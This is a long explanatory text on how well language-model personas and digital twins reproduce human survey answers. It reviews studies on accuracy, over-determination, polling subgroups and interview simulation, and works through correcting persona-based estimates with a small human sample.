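Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, reached a correlation of 0.590, three times the mega-study's. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984, as an example of the untidy customer records that companies collect. They tested three open models (Qwen3 30B, Gemma 4 26B and Ministral 3 14B) on 500 people and 183 questions.

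The researchers added recorded answers in four equal steps, starting with the questions on which people differed most. These are the results for Qwen3, with the answers written into the prompt as a conversation:

| Content of the persona | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Empty persona | 0.65–0.66 | none (set to 0) |
| 38 demographic facts | 0.706 | 0.265 |
| A quarter of the other 728 answers added | 0.706 | 0.248 |
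| Half added | 0.732 | 0.351 |
| Three-quarters added | 0.754 | 0.434 |
| All added | 0.762 | 0.504 |
| All added, with the model reasoning before it answers | 0.767 | 0.590 |

Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.788. Reasoning improved Qwen3's correlation but made each answer take about 21 times as long.

Unlike in the mega-study, personal information clearly helped, raising accuracy by almost 11 points over the empty persona. The models' answers were also not always less varied than people's. Averaged over all the set-ups, their standard deviation was 88% of the human one for Gemma 4, 99% for Qwen3 and 107% for Ministral 3.

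Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that each answer in the German survey reveals more about a person than an answer in Twin-2K-500, but the choice of test questions probably matters at least as much. They picked the 183 questions at random from the same survey that supplied the personas, after removing near-duplicates. More than half concerned migration and integration, housing, or employment, and only 3.8% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A twin whose prompt described someone's job in detail might be asked another question about that job, but twins in the mega-study had to react to situations that the recorded answers never mentioned. The German result is good evidence that twins can fill gaps in a customer database, and much weaker evidence that they can predict reactions to a new product.

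The study also clarifies the finding that personas match best when everybody agrees. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the questions into three groups by how well the empty persona did on them. Including all the recorded answers added only 2.2 points on the easiest third, where accuracy was about 90% whatever the prompt contained, and 8.6 points on the hardest third. A high match rate on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of a persona's quality, because its recorded details matter most where the common answer is wrong.

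Choosing the questions for the prompt on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random, so the number of answers mattered more than selecting questions this way. Quoting the answers gave higher accuracy than summarizing them, by up to 2.4 points for Qwen3 and 9.8 for Ministral 3 when the prompt contained everything. For example, one woman had chosen the lowest of six points, "Does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed when others distract her. The summary included only that she does not get annoyed, which loses the strength of her answer. The quoted version is nearly three times as long.

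### Polls and the groups within them

Pollsters need accurate figures both for a whole population and for groups within it, such as voters of one party. Errors in the group figures may not show in the total.

For example, suppose half of a population are Democrats and half are Republicans, and 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. Total support is 55%. If a silicon sample shows 90% support among Democrats and 20% among Republicans, its total is also 55%, but each party's figure is wrong by 20 points and the gap between the parties is 70 points instead of 30.

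The Pew Research Center found errors of this kind when it tested digital twins in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that surveys of twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

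Pew Research Center notes that silicon samples understate how much the public disagrees. They can do this while also exaggerating the differences between groups, if the personas within each group are too alike.

The survey company Verasight has published figures for similar errors. Like Pew, it surveys real people, but it sells those surveys, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated respondents. Its first test used five OpenAI models to generate 1,500 answers and compared them with those of 1,500 real respondents. GPT-4o mini did best, and the newer o3 and GPT-5, tested later, did worse. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the errors on two standard questions: approval of Donald Trump and which party people would vote for in Congress. The totals were wrong by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The figures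 for the main demographic groups were wrong by about 8 points on average, and for Black respondents by as much as 15 on disapproval of Trump. The models also almost never answered "don't know", whereas about 3% of people did.

Adding information did not reliably solve the problem. For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight gave GPT-5 voter turnout data and an attitude for each persona and had it reason before answering. Accuracy sometimes fell, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was wrong by 11.3 points. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) extended the tests to non-political questions and again found that the samples did not reproduce human response patterns.

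A later Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns), tested a system of digital twins. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on the congressional vote, but was wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model may be reproducing the usual result from its training text. If so, accuracy on such questions doesn't show how well a silicon sample will do on a question nobody has asked before, which is when a company would most want to use one.

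Morris and colleagues also increased the number of personas from 500 to 5,000, which lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a survey of people, ten times as many respondents would cut the random error by about two-thirds. But a larger sample reduces only random error, so if the model gives conservative personas views that are too liberal, adding more personas will not correct that bias.

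### Ranking products

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of personas comes from market research. In 2025, researchers at PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive compared personas with people using 57 surveys about personal care products, which had 9,300 human responses. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which now have successors. They report that the personas reached about 90% of human retest reliability in ranking the products.

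Part of this success comes from how the researchers collected the answers. Models asked to choose a number from 1 to 5 tend to pick the same few numbers. Here, each persona instead wrote a sentence or two about whether it would buy the product, which preserved differences in opinion that a single number would have hidden. Software then compared the meaning of each answer with reference statements for the five points of the scale and converted the similarities into a probability for each point.

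The 90% is again a score relative to human consistency, and it concerns which products get higher average ratings, not which people give them. The personas could rank products correctly without resembling any particular respondent. That is the right measure for a company choosing which of several toothpastes to develop, and the mega-study's low correlation across people is largely irrelevant to that choice.

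PyMC Labs can sell the method to clients and Colgate-Palmolive can use it to spend less on surveys, so both stand to gain from a good result. The study also measured only what people said they would buy. People often overstate their interest in a new product, and personas that imitate their survey answers would reproduce that overstatement.

A test with about 330,000 bank customers comes closer to actual behaviour. In *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that, for two kinds of financial offer, messages personalized with the help of digital twins got higher response rates than the bank's usual messages. But the test does not isolate the effect of the AI, because simpler personalization, for example with the bank's existing customer categories, might have worked as well.

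## Why a description does not reproduce a person's attitudes or experience

An accurate description can still fit many people. Plenty of divorced women in their fifties with a high school diploma work for local governments, as the invented Michigan dispatcher does, and they don't all agree about contracting out public services. A prompt with only those facts doesn't specify which of these women the model should answer as. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, cited by Fröhling and colleagues, found that people with the same demographics had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

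This many-to-one problem limits every method of predicting people from descriptions, including ordinary regression. Language models add errors of their own. Dividing up the variation in people's answers helps separate those errors from the limit that all methods share.

### Variation between profiles and within them

Let X be a person's profile, meaning everything the prompt states about them, and let Y be their answer to a question. The variance of the answers (the square of their standard deviation) has two parts:

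Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

E[Y | X] is the average answer of people with profile X. The first term of the sum is how much these averages differ between profiles, and the second is how much answers differ among people with the same profile.

Suppose two people with profile A answer 1 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and two people with profile B answer 3 and 7. The average answer is 3 for profile A and 5 for profile B. The total variance is 5, of which 1 is between the profiles and 4 is within them, so the profile accounts for a fifth of the variance.

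A model that gives every persona its typical answer produces 3, 3, 5 and 5. Both group averages are right, but the variation within the groups is gone. A model that produces 2, 2, 6 and 6 still has the right overall average, but the gap between the groups is twice as large as it is among people. The variance between profiles is now 4, or 0.8 of the total human variance instead of 0.2, which is a simple example of over-determination.

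Adding a fact to a profile can explain some of the variation among people who share that profile. If two of them support different parties, stating the party may explain why they disagree. Some variation will remain whatever the prompt contains, because people do not always give the same answer when asked the same question again.

### 14,000 people and their personas

*Answering the persona, not the person* measured these parts for 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona contained 31 attributes of one respondent: their country, nine facts about their background and circumstances, and 21 ratings of how much they cared about values such as tradition and equal treatment. No language model wrote any of this content. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which both now have successors, took on each persona and answered 15 questions on subjects such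 as trust, immigration and religion. One of the two researchers founded a company that offers synthetic samples, so he had no obvious commercial reason to find fault with them.

Hardly any two respondents share all 31 attributes, so the researchers could not simply average the answers of identical people. They used regression to predict answers from the attributes, separately for the people and for each model, and tested each prediction on respondents left out of the fit. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the variance of people's answers set to 1:

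| Variance of the answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona's attributes | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The attributes produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5 mini's. The rest of the variation in people's answers comes partly from personal history, mood and careless answering, and most of it is missing from the models' answers.

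Over-determination and under-dispersion are different faults, and a set of personas can have one without much of the other. Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's, but much more of the variation came from the profile, so checking only the standard deviations would have revealed little. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers varied considerably more than people's. On interest in politics, by contrast, GPT-5 mini chose "quite interested" for 88.6% of personas, compared with 33.2% of people, which left little variation for the profile to explain.

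Noise in survey answers could explain the whole gap between the human figure and GPT-5 mini's only if it made up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer. If noise made up 30%, correcting for it would raise the explained share for humans from 0.192 to 0.274. The matching figure for GPT-5 mini, as a share of its own variance and with its own randomness removed, is 0.88.

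The models' answers also depended on different attributes from people's answers. When Europeans were asked whether the government should reduce income differences, the best predictor of their answers was their country, which accounted for 36% of the explained variation, while the value they placed on equal treatment accounted for 14%. In GPT-5 mini's answers, equal treatment accounted for 67%. The models tended to rely on the value closest in meaning to the question. The prompts may have encouraged this by always listing the values last, directly before the question.

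### Answers that move together, repeat and fill gaps

Three further tests looked at how the models' answers hang together. One counted how many independent patterns the 15 answers contain, using the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₁₅²)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the questions' correlation matrix, and each measures the variation along one independent direction. The ratio would be 1 if all the answers rose and fell together and 15 if they were all unrelated. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5 mini. A few of a persona's answers therefore predict the rest better than a real person's would, and combinations of opinions that seem not to belong together are probably too rare among personas.

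Another test measured how much of the missing variation returned when the model answered again. GPT-5 mini answered every question three times as each of 1,000 personas. In 58% of cases, all three answers were the same. The variance between repeats was 0.098, only 12% of the 0.808 variance among people that the attributes leave unexplained. This variation also doesn't reflect lasting differences between people. Someone who is more trusting than their profile suggests will probably still be so next month, but a random departure from the model's typical answer doesn't carry over to the next call.

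In the last test, the researchers withheld the three attributes that had best predicted GPT-5 mini's answers to each question, either by deleting those lines or by replacing their values with "not recorded". The variance explained by the persona fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230 with deletion and 0.219 with "not recorded". (The starting figure differs from the one in the table because this test used 1,000 personas.) The answers also became less varied, with the share of the most common answer rising from 45% to 55%. In an earlier run that withheld only the best predictor, the attribute that had ranked second became the best predictor on 13 of the 15 questions.

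If a persona prompt leaves out an important fact, the model answers just as firmly from the remaining facts, and its output contains no warning that anything is missing.

### From the typical answer to the individual

The variance figures also help explain why personas can follow group patterns fairly well and still match individuals poorly. When a profile explains 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, those answers correlate at about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192) with the estimated typical answers. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the same typical answers. The personas were closer to the typical answers than the people were because people's answers also depend on many things outside the profile.

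Now suppose that the typical answer is the only thing connecting a persona's answer with its person's. In other words, once the typical answer is taken into account, whatever else is in the model's answer has nothing to do with whatever else is in the person's. The correlations then multiply:

0.59 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26

The observed correlation between Gemini's answers and those of the matched individuals was 0.28. For GPT-5 mini, the product is 0.55 × 0.44, or about 0.24, and the observed correlation was 0.26. The paper does not report these products, which are calculated from its averages, but they are close enough to the observed correlations to suggest that the personas contained little information about individuals beyond what the typical answer provides.

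By this estimate, a perfect model given the same 31 attributes would raise the correlation from 0.28 to at most 0.44. That limit depends on the regression method. A more flexible method that allowed attributes to interact explained 20.8% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.46. More informative attributes could raise the limit much more. In the German household survey, adding hundreds of recorded answers to the demographic facts nearly doubled the correlation.

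Models that follow the typical pattern can still get the averages wrong. On a typical question, the average answer differed from the human average by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5 mini. Both sets of personas were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change and less religious than the people they represented.

### Why the models exaggerate

The many-to-one problem cannot explain over-determination, where the profile influences the answers too much. A model that gave each person the typical answer for their profile would produce a variance of 0.192 between profiles, but Gemini produced 0.617, so the excess has another cause.

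Instruction tuning is the explanation with the most experimental support. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested it mostly without personas, by giving models a distribution and asking them to draw from it. When GPT-4o was asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

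The researchers then compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five such distributions. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that a model put on the wrong answers:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In OLMo 2, the error grew at each stage of training after the base model, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training does not in itself cause this increase, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained much further on material other than instructions did slightly better than its base model.

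In the most direct test, researchers changed only the weights, adding different amounts of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error was 0.20 with none of the difference (the base model), 0.46 with all of it (the released tuned model) and 0.52 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that instruction tuning narrows a model's answers, though it comes from small models doing artificial tasks.

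Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, made a similar comparison with personas. They put 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey to three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models gave free-text answers as members of six groups, such as Republicans or people with high incomes, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. The differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and roughly twice their real size in the tuned models' answers.

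Instruction tuning seems to turn an understatement into an exaggeration, which fits the results for the European personas. The base models were not very accurate either. On average, they put about 0.25 to 0.27 of the probability on the wrong answers, hardly better than the 0.27 from spreading the answers evenly over the four options, although they did clearly better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The tuned models' errors were 0.37 to 0.46. Developers do not release the base versions of the strongest models, so Grief-Albert and colleagues could not check whether the same difference exists in those models. The tested models had also learned from text written up to five or six years after the survey.

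It is less clear why tuning has this effect. The model may play its Assistant character, which in turn plays the persona, so that the same personality influences every simulated person. Or tuning may just make the output less random. Grief-Albert and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not test them.

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* attributes another fault, the loss of unattractive traits, to instruction tuning. It calls this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. The effect would explain the cheerful personas that Li and colleagues found, and perhaps the European personas' interest in politics. The evidence for it is weaker, because although tuned models are worse at predicting what people write on Reddit, that doesn't show which human traits they have lost. Repeating Li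 and colleagues' simulated elections with personas written by base models would be a better test.

Another proposed cause is that outsiders wrote much of the training text about groups. The experiments with outsiders' imitations and with names support this only indirectly, because they changed only the prompt, not the training text. This cause may also explain why the models rely on values close to the question's topic. Writers often connect equality with redistribution, but they seldom attribute their opinions to the country they live in.

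Models also draw on knowledge that the person described would lack, as the digital twins' factual answers and the reflection tests showed. But this can only distort responses to questions that have a correct answer, so it cannot explain why a persona's values determine how far it trusts other people.

### Accounts with no events behind them

Besides measuring attitudes on a scale, researchers interview people about what happened to them and what it meant to them. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can take the place of the person being interviewed. They asked 19 researchers who interview people professionally to choose a recent project and repeat part of it with GPT-4 Turbo playing a participant. The researchers could compare its answers with their real transcripts.

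Many of the researchers were impressed at first. One had studied care homes, and the complaints the model generated about having no say in daily routines closely matched what residents had told him. After several more questions, the researchers began to have doubts. The answers were long and orderly but mentioned few particular people, places or days. A researcher who had interviewed ride-share drivers found none of the kind of stories drivers tell, such as one about a car that broke down on a Saturday evening. Another, who had put a lot of background into the prompt, found that the model mostly repeated it.

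Some replies tied opinions too closely to the persona's profile. One simulated student began an opinion on remote learning with "As a 45-year-old sophomore", but real participants do not always attribute their opinions to a detail in their profile. When another researcher described a low-income Latina student entering an elite university, the model's response focused on what her community lacked. Without the demographic details, the model described a student with ample resources and a supportive family.

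The study is limited and already dated as evidence about the style of simulated interviews. A newer model might well do better on all of this. The participants also knew they were talking to a machine, most were sceptical beforehand, and nobody tested whether they could tell unlabelled transcripts apart.

Its main argument, which does not depend on style, is that an interview is evidence about experience because the speaker's account results, however imperfectly, from something that happened to them. If a driver mentions a breakdown, either a car broke down or the driver is mistaken or lying, and the interviewer can try to find out which. A model's mention of a breakdown does not come from any such event. It shows that such stories are plausible, which the researcher may already have known.

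A real participant can also correct the researcher. One of the 19 researchers had assumed that ride-share apps gave drivers too little information, until some drivers told her they got all they needed. GPT-4 Turbo's answers tended to agree with whatever the question implied. People also correct themselves. An occupational therapist first described the recommended practice of not separating residents with dementia from the others, and admitted only on the fourth day that staff often did separate them. A model can produce either account, but there is no real care home where a researcher could check which one is true.

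Simulating participants also raises a problem of consent. An interviewer could tell that one gig worker knew more than he wanted to share about how workers rent accounts. A simulated worker would not have the same reason to hold back, and its answer may draw on what real workers wrote for one another in online forums, though they never agreed to take part in a study. Kapania and colleagues borrow the term "surrogate effect" to describe how technology that stands in for people in this way displaces those it is supposed to represent and hides the work it was built from.

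The argument is strongest against invented life stories, because nobody lived them. A digital twin built from a real interview is based on events in someone's life, and the participant can consent, as Park and colleagues' participants did. But if the twin describes a childhood illness that the interview never covered, that illness is invented too. The argument hardly affects predictions, because a forecast of how many drivers will report feeling unsafe at night can be right even if the model has no experience of driving.

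### The case for simulating anyway

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can reduce five serious faults in simulations: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, results that look right but arise in ways unlike human thought, and poor performance on new kinds of question. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot studies and exploration, where a later study with people can catch false leads.

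Their strongest example is a test by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the average effects of treatments in 70 American survey experiments. It scored 91% on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople. This fits the division of variance, because an average effect leaves out the differences between individuals that personas reproduce worst. But Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, from which researchers have the most to learn.

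One proposed remedy, which has since been tested, is to ask the model for an expert's prediction instead of having it play a respondent. On 100 survey questions, GPT-4o put 0.46 of its probability on the wrong answers when researchers combined the answers of 100 personas, and 0.22 when they asked it once for the whole distribution. Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that tuned models were better at estimating a group's answers than at giving them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error of the models they asked for estimates, at 0.14. The remedy works, but it replaces the personas with a table of percentages, which leaves no individual respondents to interview or follow.

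Raising the temperature is a less promising remedy. GPT-4o sometimes gave one answer such a high probability that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest permitted setting is 2. Using base models widens the range of answers but shrinks the differences between groups. Using richer recorded information has produced the best results so far, as the interviews and the German survey show, and it is the only one of these remedies that addresses the many-to-one problem.

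In exploratory work, personas can help researchers find ambiguous questions and missing answer options. They are a poor guide to how many participants a study needs, which is a common purpose of a pilot. The required number is proportional to the variance of the answers, and GPT-5 mini's average variance was 0.615 relative to that of human answers. A researcher relying on it would therefore recruit about 62 people for every 100 needed, even if the simulated effect size were correct.

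Exploratory research also looks for unexpected results, which answers close to the typical one are unlikely to provide. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for choosing exactly one less than their opponent. People's choices varied widely around a median of 17, while the models nearly always chose 19 or 20. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that this lack of variety is a limit of current models, not just a result of careless design. The problem matters most in simulations of whole societies, where the patterns being studied depend on people behaving differently from one another.

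The proposed remedies all aim to make simulated answers more accurate, so they do not address the objection about lived experience, which is not about accuracy. In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests, since most of the interviewers in Kapania and colleagues' study could imagine testing their questions on a model when pilot participants were hard to find. One warned that this could still steer a project towards subjects that real participants would never have raised. In the ride-share study, a model that accepted the premise about missing information would also have confirmed the interviewer's mistake before she had spoken to any drivers.

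## Testing and correcting a set of personas with human answers

The ride-share researcher learned of her mistake from real drivers, and any test of personas likewise needs answers from real people. A few hundred human answers can show roughly how wrong the personas are, and a statistical method can then use them to correct an average of the personas' answers.

Suppose a county wants to know what share of its adult residents would support hiring private contractors to clear snow. It plans to ask 10,000 personas built from census records.

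### A testing procedure

1. State the task and the population. "Estimate the share of adult residents who would answer yes to this question" is specific enough to test. "Explore local attitudes to contracting out" is not, because no human answer could show that the personas got it wrong.

2. Choose the measure that the decision depends on, and settle how large an error is acceptable before seeing any results. The county needs an accurate average, not a high correlation across people. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, match eleven tests to the purposes a study might have, and deliberately set no universal pass mark.

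3. Run an empty persona and a demographics-only persona as baselines, with the same model, settings and number of calls. If the full personas do no better than the demographic ones, the extra content isn't helping with this question. Richer profiles improved predictions for some of the nine models that Chidichimo and colleagues tested and worsened them for others, so a good result with one model doesn't carry over to the next.

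4. Ask new questions, since the model may already know published results, and keep people's answers to them out of the prompts. Anyone who adjusts the prompt until it fits some human answers needs other answers to test it on.

5. Compare the spread of the answers, and the results for each group that matters to the decision. This takes enough people in every group. With 50 people, a result near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 7 points, so the test can detect only large mistakes.

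6. Repeat the test with other wordings and at least one other model.

7. Report the full prompt, the exact model version, the temperature, the number of answers per persona and the source of each detail.

The fourth step should include some cases where people show no effect. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a test on 156 published studies in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A test that covered only successful experiments would have missed this. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that a match on one task cannot guarantee that the model will avoid systematic errors on another.

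The sixth step matters because small choices can change the result. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* compared 252 combinations of model, prompt format, settings and background information on two psychological scales. The match with human data varied widely, and combinations that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. When a researcher tries many combinations and reports the best one, its close match is partly due to luck, so it needs to be tested again on a new set of human answers.

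Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, advise comparing models before paying for human answers, since this requires only model calls. They would abandon the personas if two models rank the groups very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). Agreement between models is much weaker evidence in the personas' favor, because models can share an error.

### What published studies leave out

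*Whose Personae?* shows how often researchers skip the first and last steps. It reviewed 63 papers published at leading AI conferences between January 2023 and April 2025, and turned its findings into a six-part checklist:

| Part of the checklist | What to report | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The task and the setting in which people will use the results | 16% of papers addressed a specific domain, such as healthcare |
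| Population | Whom the personas represent, and by which attributes | 43% aimed at an undifferentiated general population |
| Data source | Where the personas came from and how much a model wrote | 33% reused an existing collection unchanged |
| Ecological validity | Whether the personas and the situation resemble real ones | 65% did not discuss whether the personas were representative |
| Reproducibility | The code, the complete set of personas and their documentation | 70% linked to a code repository, though some contained only sample personas |
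| Generalizability | Baselines, funding, limitations and the researchers' own background | No paper discussed how the researchers' background might affect the work |

The largest share of these papers (44%) dealt with personalization, such as adapting a chatbot to its user, so the percentages may not describe simulated surveys well. The checklist also mainly covers documentation, so a study can complete it and still have inaccurate personas. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a companion to the *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, asks researchers to state what level of validity they claim and for which subgroups. Readers would then at least know which human evidence to look for.

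### Repeatable answers can be wrong

Simulations are easy to rerun, but a stable result is not necessarily a correct one. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested this with a survey on plant-based alternatives to meat, repeated in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples, according to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary from the research centre that published the study.

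When one prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the average pass rate for consistency between waves was 0.59. Generating respondents in sequence raised it to 0.75. Writing a varied set of personas first and expanding it into a larger sample raised it to 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for people. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from wave to wave, but opinions of particular products were much less stable, as were the relationships between answers.

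Repeating a simulation can't expose a bias that is the same in every run, just as adding more personas can't correct one.

Newer models often give very consistent answers when asked the same questions again. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) put the same questions to 30 simulated respondents 20 times. Of 31 models, 23 matched or exceeded a published figure for the consistency of people who answer twice, and GPT-5.4 was among the most consistent. Chidichimo and colleagues count too much consistency as a fault, since people change their answers. Simulated respondents should therefore change their answers about as often as people do, a rate that a researcher can measure only by asking some people twice.

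### Correcting an average

Now suppose the county surveys 200 randomly chosen residents and builds a persona for each from the same kind of census record it used for the other 10,000. Of the 10,000 personas, 62% say yes. Of the 200 residents, 50% say yes, compared with 60% of their personas. The personas overstate support among these residents by 10 points, so the county subtracts 10 from 62 and estimates that 52% of all residents would say yes.

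Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the general formula, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference:

estimate = λ × (average of the large set of personas) + average of (person's answer − λ × own persona's answer)

The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the personas, to 1, which uses their answers in full. With λ = 1, the county's estimate is 0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52. A constant error in the personas' answers shifts both 0.62 and 0.60 by the same amount, so it cancels. Even if the personas are badly biased, the estimate will be right on average, provided that the 200 residents are a random sample of the population that the 10,000 personas represent.

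Being right on average doesn't make an estimate precise. Precision depends on how well the personas match individual residents:

| | Persona says yes | Persona says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident says yes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Resident says no | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Coding yes as 1 and no as 0, the gap between resident and persona is +1 for 20 people, −1 for 40 and 0 for 140. These gaps have a variance of 60/200 − 0.10² = 0.29. The residents' answers alone have a variance of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The standard errors are therefore

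- residents alone: √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points
- corrected with λ = 1: √(0.29/200 + 0.24/10,000) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

The county would have done better to ignore its personas, because they disagree with individual residents so often that subtracting their answers adds more noise than it removes. When personas' answers vary as much as people's, using them at full weight helps only if the correlation between the personas' and people's answers is above 0.5.

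### Choosing the weight

A smaller weight keeps the useful part of the personas' answers while adding less noise. When the set of personas is much larger than the human sample, the best weight is the covariance between people's and personas' answers divided by the variance of the personas' answers. Here the covariance is 80/200 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.10 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so λ is about 0.42. The remaining variance is 0.25 − 0.10²/0.24 = 0.208, and the standard error falls to about 3.2 points.

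The 200 residents' personas answer yes less often than the full set (60% against 62%), which suggests that the sample slightly over-represents people who would answer no. The formula therefore adds 0.42 times that two-point difference to the residents' 50%, giving an estimate of 50.8%.

Krsteski and colleagues tested both weights with 100 human answers to each of three questions: how many calories people ate in a day, how their standard of living compares with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used GPT-4o mini and three small open models, all of which now have successors. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true average. It also shows the change in effective sample size, the number of people whose answers alone would give the same precision:

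| Content of the persona | Error, uncorrected | Error, λ = 1 | Error, best λ | Effective sample size, λ = 1 | Effective sample size, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | −32% | +4% |
| Demographics and a model's summary of earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | −36% | +7% |

Averaged over the four models, the best weight produced its largest gain, 14%, on the calorie question. The best weights on the personas' answers averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human averages. The personas therefore deserve less credit for the large drop in error than it suggests.

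Tigre and Souto use the same ratio of covariance to variance, which they call a calibration slope, to decide whether to keep the personas for each customer group. In their worked example, one group's slope of 0.48 is below their limit of 0.5, so they advise relying on the human answers alone. The county's 0.42 would also fail, although its personas improve the estimate. The limit makes sense for deciding whether to use personas uncorrected, but it is too strict as a test of whether they can add precision.

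### What the personas are worth

With the best weight and a very large set of personas, the effective sample size depends only on the number of people n and the correlation r between their answers and their personas':

effective sample size = n / (1 − r²)

In the county's case r is 0.41, so its 200 residents are worth about 240. The table applies the formula to correlations from earlier studies:

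| Correlation | Where it comes from | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Digital twins in the Columbia mega-study | 208 |
| 0.28 | European personas played by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 217 |
| 0.59 | Best result in the German household survey | 307 |

At a correlation of 0.20, the personas replace eight people. If a completed survey costs $5, that saves $40, which has to cover 10,200 persona answers and the work of setting them up. Adding more personas doesn't help, because 208 is already the limit for an unlimited number. Each twin in the mega-study also required a very long questionnaire, so building thousands of them to save eight short interviews wouldn't be worthwhile. Personas make more financial sense when the records already exist and people are expensive to reach. For example, replacing eight specialist doctors at $200 each would save $1,600.

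Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how much adding model predictions to human answers increased the effective sample size on 83 questions from two large American surveys. They gave personas containing demographic and economic facts to language models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For estimates of averages, the best language model raised the effective sample size by 2.6% on health questions and 2.8% on opinion questions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys raised it by 12.2% and 7.5%. Gains were usually smaller for estimates of differences between groups with other characteristics held constant.

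A language model has an advantage when a question is new, because it needs no earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5 mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with their actual answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 answers and needed about 1,000 to match that 0.44.

The gain also differs between questions, so a survey needn't ask every question of the same number of people. Wei and Zhu suggest shifting interviews towards the questions that the models predict badly. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of human answers this way before collecting any.

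### What a correction cannot repair

The correction changes the average but not the individual answers. The county can't rely on its 10,000 personas to explain why they object to contractors, because they are the same personas that overstated support by 10 points.

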